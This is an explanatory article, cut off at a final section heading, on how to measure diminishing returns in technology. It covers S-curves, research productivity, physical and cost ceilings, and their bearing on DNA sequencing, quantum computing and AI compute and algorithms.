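# Diminishing returns in biotechnology, quantum computing and AI algorithms

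## What a slowdown looks like and how it is measured

Diminishing returns occur when each further unit of effort or money yields less than the one before it. In technology, the term usually refers to rates of improvement. Long-range forecasts often extend a current rate, such as a price that halves every two years, decades into the future, so their accuracy depends heavily on whether that rate lasts. Forecasters do this for DNA sequencing and the medicines that may come from it, for quantum computers, and for AI algorithms. People disagree about whether progress is slowing in each of these fields, partly because they use "diminishing returns" to mean different things.

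### Three meanings of diminishing returns

The simplest definition of a slowdown is a fall in the yearly percentage gain. Clancy's short review, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives American corn as a simplified example. Yields rose from roughly 100 bushels an acre in 1980 to about 150 in 2008, while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. The gain was a fairly steady 1.5 bushels a year, so yearly growth fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Any quantity that grows by a fixed amount each year slows in percentage terms. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, whose 2020 paper set off much of the current debate, would count this as a decline because constant effort no longer produces constant percentage growth. Their critics reply that the same research still produced the same number of extra bushels each year. Both sides accept the figures but disagree about whether percentage growth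 is the right measure.

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for half a century, a regularity known as Moore's law, but Bloom and his co-authors found that the research effort behind those doublings rose nearly twentyfold. Research productivity is the yearly percentage improvement divided by the research input, meaning the people, money, equipment and computing that go into research. Because the percentage improvement held steady while the input grew, research productivity for chips fell to about a twentieth of its starting value. A graph of transistor counts alone does not show this decline.

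A technology can also keep improving at full speed while each improvement does less for its users. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured what extra computing did for five tasks. Ten times the computing made three-day temperature forecasts a third of a degree more accurate. That is about a tenth of a degree per doubling, whether from one machine to two or from a thousand to two thousand. Chess programs similarly gained 242 points on the Elo rating scale for each tenfold increase. As long as computing got cheaper quickly, users hardly noticed how much of it each step required. If it stops getting cheaper, the next third of a degree will cost ten times as much as the last.

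The corn example fits two of these descriptions, since both the percentage gain and research productivity fell. Telling the descriptions apart requires different data for each. A series of prices or yields can show a falling percentage gain, but detecting rising effort also requires data on research spending, and detecting fading usefulness requires some measure of the benefit to users.

### Ceilings and floors

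A physical ceiling is a level of performance that the laws of physics do not allow a technology to pass. For example, engineers rate lamps in lumens per watt, and the lumen weights light by how well the human eye sees it. Murphy (2013), in *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*, calculated that even a white lamp that wasted no energy would give only 250 to 370 lumens per watt. Most of that range comes from different choices about how much of the spectrum's edges a lamp may leave out and still count as white, so even a limit set by physics depends on exactly how the product is defined.

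It also matters whether a limit applies to one design or to the whole technology. The U.S. Department of Energy's *2018 Solid-State Lighting* (2019) gives a practical limit of 255 lumens per watt for LEDs that produce white light with a phosphor coating, and an ultimate theoretical limit of 325 for designs that emit the colours directly. An engineer who reaches 255 with a phosphor-coated LED can still improve efficiency by switching to the other design.

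A cost floor is the level below which a product's price cannot fall while part of its cost stays fixed. Suppose a lamp sold by mail costs $100, with $90 for the lamp and $10 for postage, and the manufacturer halves the cost of the lamp every year. The customer pays $55 after one year, $32.50 after two and $21.25 after three. The yearly price cut shrinks from 45% to 41% to 35%, although the manufacturer is cutting its own costs as fast as before. The price cannot fall below $10 unless delivery gets cheaper, which may well happen.

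Forecasters have set cost floors too high before. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford thesis on technology forecasting, cites a finding that nearly all the major models of climate and the economy assumed solar plants would cost around €1 per watt or more in 2050. The average cost was already €0.995 per watt in 2019.

### Exponential growth and halving time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. At 40% a year, it multiplies by about 29 in a decade. Prices, error rates and computing requirements fall as technology improves, and the most convenient measure for them is the halving time, which is how long the quantity takes to fall by half. If the computing needed for a task falls fourfold in a year, it has halved twice, so the halving time is six months. For a yearly improvement factor f, the halving time is 12 × ln 2 / ln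 f months, or about seven and a half months for a threefold improvement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses this conversion to show that three estimates of AI progress nearly agree, although one is stated as a halving every 8 months and the others as roughly fourfold and threefold gains a year.

Under steady exponential decline, the halving time stays constant, so a lengthening halving time indicates a slowdown. The mail-order lamp's price takes 1.2 years to fall from $100 to $50, another 1.4 years to reach $25, and 2.6 more years to reach $12.50, after which it never halves again.

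### S-curves

An S-curve looks exponential at first and then levels off towards a ceiling. The standard version is the logistic curve. Its yearly growth rate is r(1 − x/K), where x is the present level of the technology, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate when x is tiny compared with K. The following figures assume r = 40% a year, compounded continuously.

| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate per year | Years after the 10% mark |
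|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.6% | −6.0 |
| 10% | 36% | 0 |
| 25% | 30% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 20% | 5.5 |
| 75% | 10% | 8.2 |
| 90% | 4% | 11.0 |

When a technology following a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate is still 90% of the initial rate. If growth started at 40% a year, it is now 36%, and ordinary scatter in the measurements can easily hide that drop. Yet the technology will reach half its ceiling in only five and a half years. A forecaster who extended the 36% growth would expect it to be at 72% of the ceiling by then, and at more than five times the ceiling after eleven years.

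Fitting an S-curve to early data gives a fairly good estimate of the growth rate r but leaves the ceiling K undetermined. The logistic curve is x = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the midpoint, or inflection point, at which the absolute yearly gain is largest. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost exactly the exponential K·e^(r(t − t₀)), so a later midpoint can offset a higher ceiling. With r at 40%, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint 1.7 years later produces nearly the same early measurements.

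Wagenvoort tested how badly early fits misjudge the ceiling by simulating thousands of noisy logistic curves with a known ceiling and fitting each from its early part. When the fit used only the first 5% of the rise, the median estimate was 0.4 times the true ceiling, and estimates stayed too low until the data covered 30–40% of the rise. Another common fitting method had a better median, 0.7, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. These conditions were favorable, since every simulated technology followed a logistic curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly (2021)* likewise found that such fits tend to predict poorly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point. An S-curve fitted early will therefore often place the ceiling too low, while extending an exponential overshoots when a ceiling is near.

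### How a run of S-curves can look like steady growth

Progress from one technique may level off just as another takes over. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) examines the number of transistors per square millimetre on the densest Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. It identifies six waves, in each of which density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then barely changed for at least three. A tenfold rise every nine years means doubling every 32 or 33 months, and a simple exponential fitted to the data from 1973 onward gave 33 months, so over several decades the waves look like steady exponential growth. The six-wave model has many more parameters than an exponential, but it also did better on a statistical score that penalises extra parameters.

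The long-run trend stays exponential only if each new curve raises the ceiling by a similar factor and arrives on time. During one of the flat stretches, an observer could not have told from the density figures alone whether growth had paused or ended.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) worked out a related case in which overall capability is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. The growth rate then depends roughly on how many curves have yet to flatten, so it declines gradually and growth stops after the last one flattens. They applied the idea to figures from METR, an organisation that rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how many hours the tasks take skilled humans. METR had reported that this length had doubled every seven months since 2019. A single S-curve fitted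 to 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, put the turning point in June 2025. A version with two curves put the turning point for the underlying models in November 2024 and the one for their trained ability to reason step by step in June 2026.

The date depends heavily on the number of curves, which is a reason to distrust all of these dates. The single curve also implies a low ceiling. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value, so any model that handles tasks more than twice as long as the June 2025 level would contradict it. Ge and his co-authors present the exercise as a warning about how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a rigorous forecast of their own.

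### The yardstick in each field

The usual measure for DNA sequencing is the price in dollars of a human genome at 30x coverage, which means that laboratories read each position 30 times on average to get reliable results. They break the DNA into pieces, read the pieces, and use a computer to fit them together with the help of a reference genome. A human genome has about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA, so at 30x they read about 90 billion bases per person.

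The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of DNA sequencing for many years. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* counts labour, chemicals, machines and initial data processing. It leaves out quality control and later analysis, including finding and interpreting the variants in a person's DNA, which is what a doctor would want. Coverage also differs between machines. NHGRI assumed 6x for the older Sanger method, which has longer reads, and 30x for the short-read machines that replaced it. *Variant calling*, a guide to finding variants in sequence data, gives 60x as routine for long reads with lower accuracy per base. NHGRI also points out that a company's price may be higher or lower than its cost.

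Measuring progress in quantum computing takes at least two numbers, the logical error rate and the number of qubits. A physical qubit is a single quantum device, such as an atom, an ion or a superconducting circuit, that holds a quantum bit and makes frequent errors. A logical qubit is a more reliable quantum bit encoded across many physical ones. The machine repeatedly measures auxiliary qubits for signs of error and corrects the errors it finds. Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026), in *Scalable logical qubits*, expect useful work to begin at 100 or more qubits with error rates of around one in ten billion.

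The number of logical qubits and their error rate are each misleading alone, because a team with a fixed stock of physical qubits can make many logical qubits with high error rates or a few with low ones. A team can also lower its reported error rate by discarding every run in which it detected an error, but this works only for short calculations. If one operation in a thousand fails, 37% of runs with a thousand operations finish without an error, but only about one in 22,000 runs with ten thousand operations does. The logical error rate can't be calculated from the physical error rate alone, because it also depends on correlations between errors and on the software that decodes them. *Metriq* (2026), a paper on a shared benchmarking platform, therefore suggests also reporting how quickly logical errors fall as the error-correcting code gets larger.

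A qubit count also omits a machine's speed and layout. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) measured the largest test program each machine could run successfully. An IBM processor with 156 physical qubits ran a program of 204 operations. A Quantinuum processor with 98 physical qubits ran one of 1,504 operations, at about a thousandth of the speed.

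Progress in AI algorithms is measured by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing needed to train or run a model of a fixed capability falls. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) uses as its example an early measurement that tracked the computing needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition program, on a standard test. Effective compute is the computing used in training multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date, so a laboratory with ten times the computing and algorithms four times as efficient has forty times the effective compute.

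The main weakness of measuring algorithmic progress at a "fixed capability" is that capability depends on the test, and developers can tune a model to do well on a test without making it much better at anything else. Standard estimates also miss a good deal. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, for instance, covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and omits gains from later training. Some of what is counted as algorithmic progress also comes from better data.

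Finally, the efficiency gained from an invention can depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing as the Transformer in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as much in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds at larger sizes, part of the yearly gain in efficiency comes from larger training runs, and a laboratory that stopped enlarging its runs would lose that part even if its researchers kept inventing at the same pace.

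## The view that each step costs more than the last

A field may need more researchers every year to keep inventing at the same pace. Economists who hold this view do not expect ideas to run out. In a 2017 brief for MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, Bloom and his co-authors compare ideas with oil. Geologists repeatedly forecast that oil production would peak, but drillers then found more oil in shale and under the deep sea, which cost more to extract. If the same is true of ideas, a technology can keep improving for as long as someone pays the rising cost.

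### How to count research

The main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020). The paper tested the assumption, common in models of economic growth, that research productivity is constant, meaning that a fixed number of researchers can improve a technology by a fixed percentage every year. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* explains the reasoning behind this assumption. Research tools improve along with the rest of the economy, so the same number of people, with faster computers and more knowledge, might make ever larger gains.

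To measure research input, Bloom and his co-authors divided R&D spending by the average earnings of university graduates. A company that spends $10 million when a graduate earns $50,000 counts as having 200 researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment. Correcting for general inflation instead would bias the result, because wages tend to rise faster than prices. A laboratory that kept the same staff for forty years would seem to spend more and more on the same rate of progress.

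They mostly measured output as percentage growth, but for medicine they counted years of life saved, because life expectancy rises by a fairly steady number of years per decade.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Bloom and his co-authors estimate that chip research rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They based this on the accounts of about 40 semiconductor companies and equipment makers. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they estimated spending on chip research from the share of patents that concerned semiconductors. Other ways of counting the industry's research give a rise of between 8-fold and 26-fold. If much of the research done in the early 1970s is missing from the records, the true rise was smaller.

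Chip companies also do research for other reasons, such as saving energy. Clancy calculated that for research productivity to have stayed constant, the share of research aimed at packing in more transistors would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015. Some fall is likely, but one that steep is hard to believe. Even the lowest estimate, the 8-fold rise, would require a fall to about 12%.

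The evidence on crops is more mixed. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, research on better seed rose 23-fold for corn and sixfold for wheat. Adding research on pesticides and other crop protection shrinks those increases to about fivefold for corn and twofold for wheat. On this wider count, cotton research rose only 1.7-fold, and its research productivity improved by 1.3% a year.

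Bloom and his co-authors could not easily find research spending by disease, so they counted publications and clinical trials instead. In 1985, each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one year. But it had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research on a disease can get easier before it gets harder. The size of the decline again depends on the choice of input. From 1975 to 2006, research productivity for all cancers fell almost fivefold per trial but only 1.2-fold per publication. The number of new drugs per unit of research also fell.

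These cases might be unusual, so the economists also compared R&D spending with the growth of American listed companies. Among 469 companies with three decades of data, research input rose 3.8-fold and research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell about ninefold. Sales are a crude measure of ideas, since a company can grow by entering a new market without inventing anything. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes work by Teresa Fort and her colleagues that disputes the finding using different data on firms. Clancy reviews work by other researchers, who found similar declines among firms in Germany and China but no statistically significant decline across Japanese manufacturing industries. Clancy also covers Besiroglu's 2020 thesis on machine learning, in which research on computer vision grew about tenfold without visibly faster progress on standard tests.

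Bloom and his co-authors found that across the whole United States, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. They looked at the whole economy because research productivity could fall for each product but hold steady overall if researchers kept opening up new technologies, as electric power followed steam. They acknowledge that the few who invent new kinds of product might still be as productive as ever, if all the extra researchers went into improving existing products. They consider this unlikely, because it is hard to see why a growing economy would never assign more people to inventing new kinds of product if that work were so productive.

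### The growth equation

Economists summarise the argument in one equation:

g = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip.
- g is the yearly growth rate of A, compounded continuously.
- R is the research input.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall scale.
- λ (lambda) describes how much a larger research effort adds at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the research input doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, it raises the growth rate by only 41%.
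- β (beta) describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. If β is 0, it never gets harder. If β is 1, the same research input produces half the growth rate once A has doubled.

According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, economists first used this equation for the productivity of whole economies and later applied it to single technologies.

The equation gives a simple rule for steady progress. For g to stay constant, R^λ must grow exactly as fast as A^β. If research input grows at a yearly rate r, then R^λ grows at λr, while A^β grows at βg. Setting these equal gives

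g = (λ/β) · r.

In the long run, the technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research input. A field growing faster than this slows towards that rate, because its problems get harder faster than the growth in research input can offset. A field growing more slowly speeds up towards it.

For chips, doubling every two years means a continuous growth rate of ln 2 / 2, or about 35% a year. An 18-fold fall in research productivity over 43 years is ln 18 / 43, or 6.7% a year; Bloom and his co-authors give 6.8%. When λ is 1, research productivity is g/R = θ · A^(−β), which falls at β times the growth rate of A, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. The paper's online appendix (2019) repeats the calculation with two other wage series and again gets 0.2 after rounding.

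The table gives β for other cases in the 2017 working-paper version, with λ set to 1. The crop figures include research on crop protection. The last column, which I calculated from β, shows how much research a field needs to keep the same growth rate after its technology has doubled, compared with before.

| What improves | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Research needed after one doubling |
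|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | −6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Sales of listed companies | −11.1% | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| Productivity of the US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Soybean yields | −4.4% | 3.8 | 14 times |
| Corn yields | −6.2% | 4.5 | 23 times |
| Cotton yields | +1.3% | −0.9 | 0.5 times |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for corn, yet chips have by far the smaller β. Each doubling of the transistor count made the next one require only about 15% more research, but the industry went through more than twenty doublings, while corn yields took decades to double once. A rapid fall in research productivity can therefore mean that a field is advancing quickly and attracting a lot of money, even though each advance makes the next only slightly harder.

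A weakness in this reasoning is that the equation assumes the extra research was necessary. When growth is constant, research productivity falls exactly as fast as research input rises, whatever the reason for the rise. Bloom and his co-authors mention that companies may instead have shifted towards defensive research that protects their market position. To the extent that this happened, the true β is lower than their estimate.

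### Why ideas might get harder to find

The simplest explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Economists call this "fishing out", because fish get harder to catch as a pond empties. The effect appears in the equation as a positive β.

Another explanation is the burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, Benjamin Jones (2008) adds to Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants that one must first climb up their backs. As knowledge accumulates, new researchers have to study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and specialists have to work in teams. In one of his examples, the microprocessor, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the architecture but needed Federico Faggin, who knew how to turn it into a working chip.

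Jones tested the idea on American patents. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological categories. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between patents. The age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade, although Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up.

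Inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge specialised more and worked in larger teams but, surprisingly, did not start inventing later than others. Jones attributes this to career choice. People would avoid a field that demanded much more study for the same income, so inventors in fields with more to learn specialise instead of studying for longer.

The burden of knowledge probably explains only part of the decline. If each team produced as much as before, the growth in team size recorded in patents would reduce output per inventor by a little over 1% a year, whereas research productivity in the American economy fell by about 5% a year. Narrow specialisation may also lower productivity in ways that team size does not capture.

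Duplicated work is a third possible cause, represented in the equation by λ. When two laboratories race to the same discovery, the slower one adds little. The online appendix mentions a suggestion that drug companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends. If λ is 0.75, an 18-fold increase in chip researchers has only the effect of a ninefold one. Bloom and his co-authors reran their figures with this value, and research productivity for chips still fell by 5.1% a year. That implies a β of about 0.15, and λ/β stays at about 5.

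A period of steady growth can therefore reveal the ratio λ/β but not λ or β separately. The ratio is enough for a long-run forecast, but the separate values matter when a budget changes suddenly. Doubling the budget overnight would double the growth rate if λ is 1 but raise it by 68% if λ is 0.75.

### What happens when budgets stop growing

If research input stops growing, the equation predicts a gradual slowdown. If the initial growth rate is g₀, the rate after t years is g₀ / (1 + βg₀t), so it halves after 1/(βg₀) years, or just under 15 years for chips. Over that time the transistor count would rise about 35-fold, compared with about 170-fold if research kept growing at its old pace.

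In a field that has been growing steadily, βg₀ equals λr, so how quickly the growth rate halves after funding levels off depends on how fast research input had been rising. If λ is 1, the growth rate halves in about 14 years when input had been rising by 7% a year, and in two years when it had been rising by 50% a year. Progress therefore slows fastest in fields that had sustained it with rapidly growing budgets.

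For DNA sequencing, A could be the number of bases a laboratory can read per dollar. For quantum computing, it could be the number of qubits or the inverse of the logical error rate, and for AI, algorithmic efficiency. In each field, the view predicts steady progress only while research input grows, and a slowdown when that growth stops. In AI, the input includes both researchers and the computing used for experiments, and AI systems that do research would add to it, creating a feedback loop. The value of β could differ as much between these fields as it does between chips and corn, so the figure for chips cannot be assumed to apply to them.

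In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Bloom's co-author Charles Jones (not to be confused with Benjamin Jones) applies the same reasoning to whole economies. He argues that American growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years partly because education levels and the share of resources going to research both rose. Neither can rise forever, so growth could slow markedly. He also identifies forces that could raise growth, including talented people in China and India who previously had no chance to become researchers, and AI that could assist or replace human researchers.

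Agriculture may offer a more direct test, because American spending on agricultural research is stalling, according to *Innovation, Growth and Structural Change in American Agriculture* (Alston and Pardey, 2020). If the view is right and spending elsewhere does not offset this, growth in American yields should weaken over the following decades.

A technology that kept improving by the same percentage for decades on a flat research budget would most clearly refute this view. Cotton comes fairly close, and Clancy notes that wheat also had long periods of steady yield growth with roughly constant research. A few exceptions do not overturn a general tendency, but the view would be seriously doubtful if they became common. It would also be wrong if growth rates generally rose in proportion to research input, since research productivity would then be constant.

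Neither test is quick. Three years after a budget freeze, the growth rate for chips would have fallen only from 35% to 29%, a drop that a few good years could hide. Continued progress while budgets are rising is what one would expect if the view is correct, so it is not evidence against it. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether budgets are rising, since private companies do not have to publish details of their research input.

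## The view that physics or money sets a ceiling

Even if each step costs more than the last, a big enough research budget can keep a technology improving. Some writers, however, expect progress to stop whatever anyone spends, because a law of physics forbids the next step. Others expect it to stop because nobody will be able to afford the next step, a limit that moves whenever someone finds a cheaper method.

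### Landauer's limit

The best-known physical ceiling in computing concerns the energy it takes to erase one bit. The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed it in 1961. Before a computer resets a bit to 0, the bit may hold a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it certainly holds a 0. Nobody could work out from the reset bit which it had been. Thermodynamics requires the lost information to reappear as disorder in the surroundings, in practice as heat, and the minimum amount of heat is

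E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, about the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, would pay for some 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Cooling the computer lowers the minimum, but even a perfect refrigerator would use up the energy saved.

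Landauer's limit applies only to steps that destroy information. An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, which is 1 only if both inputs were 1. An output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs, so the step is irreversible. Engineers could in principle build computers from reversible gates, which keep enough information to run backwards. Such computers could use less energy than Landauer's limit. The limit also doesn't cap the total amount of computing, since a company with more power stations can erase more bits.

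Landauer's limit also doesn't directly restrict better algorithms, because it sets the minimum energy per erasure, not the number of erasures a task needs. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a program that checks every entry may need a million comparisons, while one that repeatedly halves the list needs about 20. The second program uses a tiny fraction of the energy on the same chip, even though Landauer's limit is the same for both. DNA sequencing, quantum machines and AI training methods each face more specific limits.

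### Growth and the number of atoms

Physics can also limit the economy as a whole. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, assumed that the world economy grows by 2% a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. He then estimated the number of atoms in the galaxy by dividing a high figure for its mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, which gives about 5 × 10⁶⁹. Even if the galaxy had 10⁷⁰ atoms, each would have to support three economies the size of today's. Nobody could get more atoms from outside the galaxy, because leaving it within 8,200 years would require travelling faster than light.

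Some readers objected that economic value can grow without using more matter, because people might keep inventing things they value more, made from the same atoms. Karnofsky took up the objection in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He had already granted in the original essay that an economy worth several of today's civilisations per atom is imaginable, but only after a far more radical change in human life than any in history, and he would not bet on it. His conclusion therefore depends on a judgement about what people could come to value as well as on arithmetic. He also cites a calculation for energy, which avoids the question of value. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would match the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years. This ceiling is firmer, but it limits the economy only if the economy needs ever more energy.

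A reply titled *This can go on pt 1* points out that although the limited number of atoms rules out growth of 2% a year over ten thousand years, slower growth could last much longer. Even if the economy already got as much value out of each atom as it ever will, spreading across the galaxy could still add 0.06% a year, more than half the growth rate of the agricultural era.

### The cost of fewer errors

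AI researchers have debated the financial ceiling more than any other. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) collected 1,058 papers on tasks such as recognising images and translating text, and compared each model's performance with the amount of computing it used. They warned that progress along existing lines was fast becoming unaffordable. Neil Thompson also worked on the study of weather forecasts and chess programs.

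The theoretical argument starts with the computing needed to train a model, which is proportional to the model's number of adjustable parameters multiplied by the number of examples it learns from. In the large models the argument covers, parameters have to grow along with the data, so the computing rises with the square of the number of examples. The typical error shrinks at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data and sixteen times the computing.

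Real models did much worse than that. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, computing rose with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took about 500 times as much. The 95% confidence interval ran from the seventh power to nearly the fourteenth. Estimating computing from the hardware and training time instead gave a central estimate of about the fourteenth power. Much of the growth in computing came from using more machines. AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five or six days in 2012, whereas NoisyStudent, the best image classifier in 2020, used about a thousand specialised chips for six days.

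Thompson and his co-authors then extended the trend. The best systems misclassified about 11.5% of ImageNet pictures. Cutting that to 5% would take 100,000 times as much computing, a figure that *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) repeats. Gradient Flow's *One Simple Chart* gives the projected cost as $100 billion. Synced (2020) reported that reaching 1% would cost more than $100 quintillion, far more than all the money in the world.

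The projected costs depend heavily on the exponent. A 100,000-fold increase in computing for the 5% target fits an exponent of 14. With an exponent of 9, it needs only about 1,800 times as much computing, and the cost falls from $100 billion to about $2 billion, which a large technology company could pay. The 1% target is out of reach with either exponent. Computing also explained only 43% of the variation in ImageNet results. A critic on the Alignment Forum complained that the paper's first version left out earlier research on how performance scales with computing. The 2022 revision mentions that research.

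Nobody paid those bills, because researchers changed their methods. By the time *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* was revised, a newer model, CoCa, had replaced NoisyStudent as the best image classifier. The original paper had already found that three years of better algorithms were worth as much as a tenfold increase in computing, or a little over a doubling each year. At that pace, algorithms alone would close a 100,000-fold gap in 15 years. Thompson and colleagues doubted that the gain applied to the most advanced models, and suspected that finding better algorithms might itself take more computing. Later estimates for language models are higher, at roughly threefold to fourfold a year.

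The forecast was conditional on progress continuing "along current lines", and its authors expected, largely correctly, that the expense would push researchers towards more efficient methods. Some readers took it as a prediction that progress would stop, but progress continued.

### Dettmers and the end of better chips

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, made a newer argument that a limit is near. A chip has to move data as well as calculate with it. Smaller transistors make calculation more efficient, but they help much less with fetching numbers from memory, because larger memories lie further from the part of the chip that calculates. A manufacturer could easily build a chip capable of ten times as many operations, but most of the added circuits would sit idle waiting for data.

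According to Dettmers, the performance of AI chips per dollar peaked around 2018. Manufacturers have since relied on improvements that work only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers. Chips went from 16 bits per number to 8 and then to 4. Only two more halvings would bring that down to a single bit, and Dettmers thinks the drawbacks of going below 4 already cancel out the benefits.

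Dettmers combines this with a general rule that linear progress needs exponential resources. The rule implies slower progress than the growth equation of Bloom and his co-authors, in which exponentially growing research sustains exponential progress. Part of the difference comes from how progress is measured, since a transistor count can double indefinitely but a test score cannot. Dettmers argues that while chips improved exponentially, developers got steady gains at a roughly steady cost. Now the cost has to grow exponentially, and in December 2025 he expected this to last "maybe one, maybe two more years". He thinks a superintelligent AI would face the same physical constraints and diminishing returns.

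The argument about moving data is based on physics, but it applies to chips that keep memory and calculation separate. A reader made this point in a comment under the essay, noting that Dettmers had left out analog devices such as memristors, which might be far more efficient. The deadline of one or two years is mainly about money, since a data centre ten times larger is physically possible.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at the computing company Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs often use only about 20% of the operations their chips could perform, and that the share is often below 10% when people use the finished models. The Information later reported a figure of about 11% for xAI, which has some 500,000 Nvidia chips. Raising use to 100% would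 give a fivefold gain from 20% and a ninefold gain from 11%. Engineers will not reach 100%, and this is another improvement that can be made only once. The computing in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, and at that rate a fivefold gain equals about eight months of growth.

Fu also argued that the models of 2025 had trained on old hardware, so they were weak evidence of what newer and larger clusters could do. Evidence on whether larger clusters are worth building is mixed. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) describes a huge machine that Microsoft and OpenAI built to train a successor to GPT-4. Lockwood, who spent that year supporting a very large training run at Microsoft, wrote that the resulting model "wasn't very good" and concluded that such machines were not worth their cost. Yet OpenAI went on to train GPT-6 Astra on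 a cluster that Nvidia's chief executive described as having more than 100,000 of the company's newer chips (The Next Web, 2026).

Dettmers suggested in late 2025 that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau. No plateau came in 2026, although the latest date he gave, late 2027, has yet to pass. He still considers AI useful, and wrote in January 2026 that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. In *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a debate on The MAD Podcast, he and Fu agreed that much depends on how well people use existing models.

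### How much room is left

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) tried to estimate how far effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits if politics, money and rising difficulty never got in the way. They present the result as a rough research note.

For software, they compare AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. They guess that GPT-6 would need 10²⁹, which makes the brain 100,000 times as efficient if each operation is equally useful. They then multiply this by 10⁴ to 10¹², because a learner could study more, use better material and have a better design than evolution produced. The result is between 10⁹ and 10¹⁷, with a midpoint of 10¹³ on a logarithmic scale.

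For chips, they use Landauer's limit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit result erases about 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, a perfect conventional chip could perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips manage about 10¹³, which leaves room for about a three-million-fold improvement, though only a 200-fold gain seems possible with the present kind of chip.

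The rest comes from building more chips. AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and they suppose its share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures.

| Where the growth comes from | Possible increase |
|---|---|
| Better software | 10¹³ (range 10⁹ to 10¹⁷) |
| More efficient chips, up to Landauer's limit | 10⁶ |
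| More chips, using solar power on Earth | 10⁵ |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | a further 10⁹ |

Multiplied together, these allow 10²⁴-fold growth on Earth and 10³³-fold growth with the whole output of the sun. The software figure is the largest and the least certain, and no law of physics supports it. It also depends on the guess about GPT-6. If a model of the same ability needed only 10²⁷ operations, the gap between it and the brain would shrink from 100,000-fold to 1,000-fold. The chip figure has a firmer basis, but reaching it would mean almost eliminating the energy that chips use to move data, which is the problem Dettmers describes.

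### When a ceiling matters to a forecast

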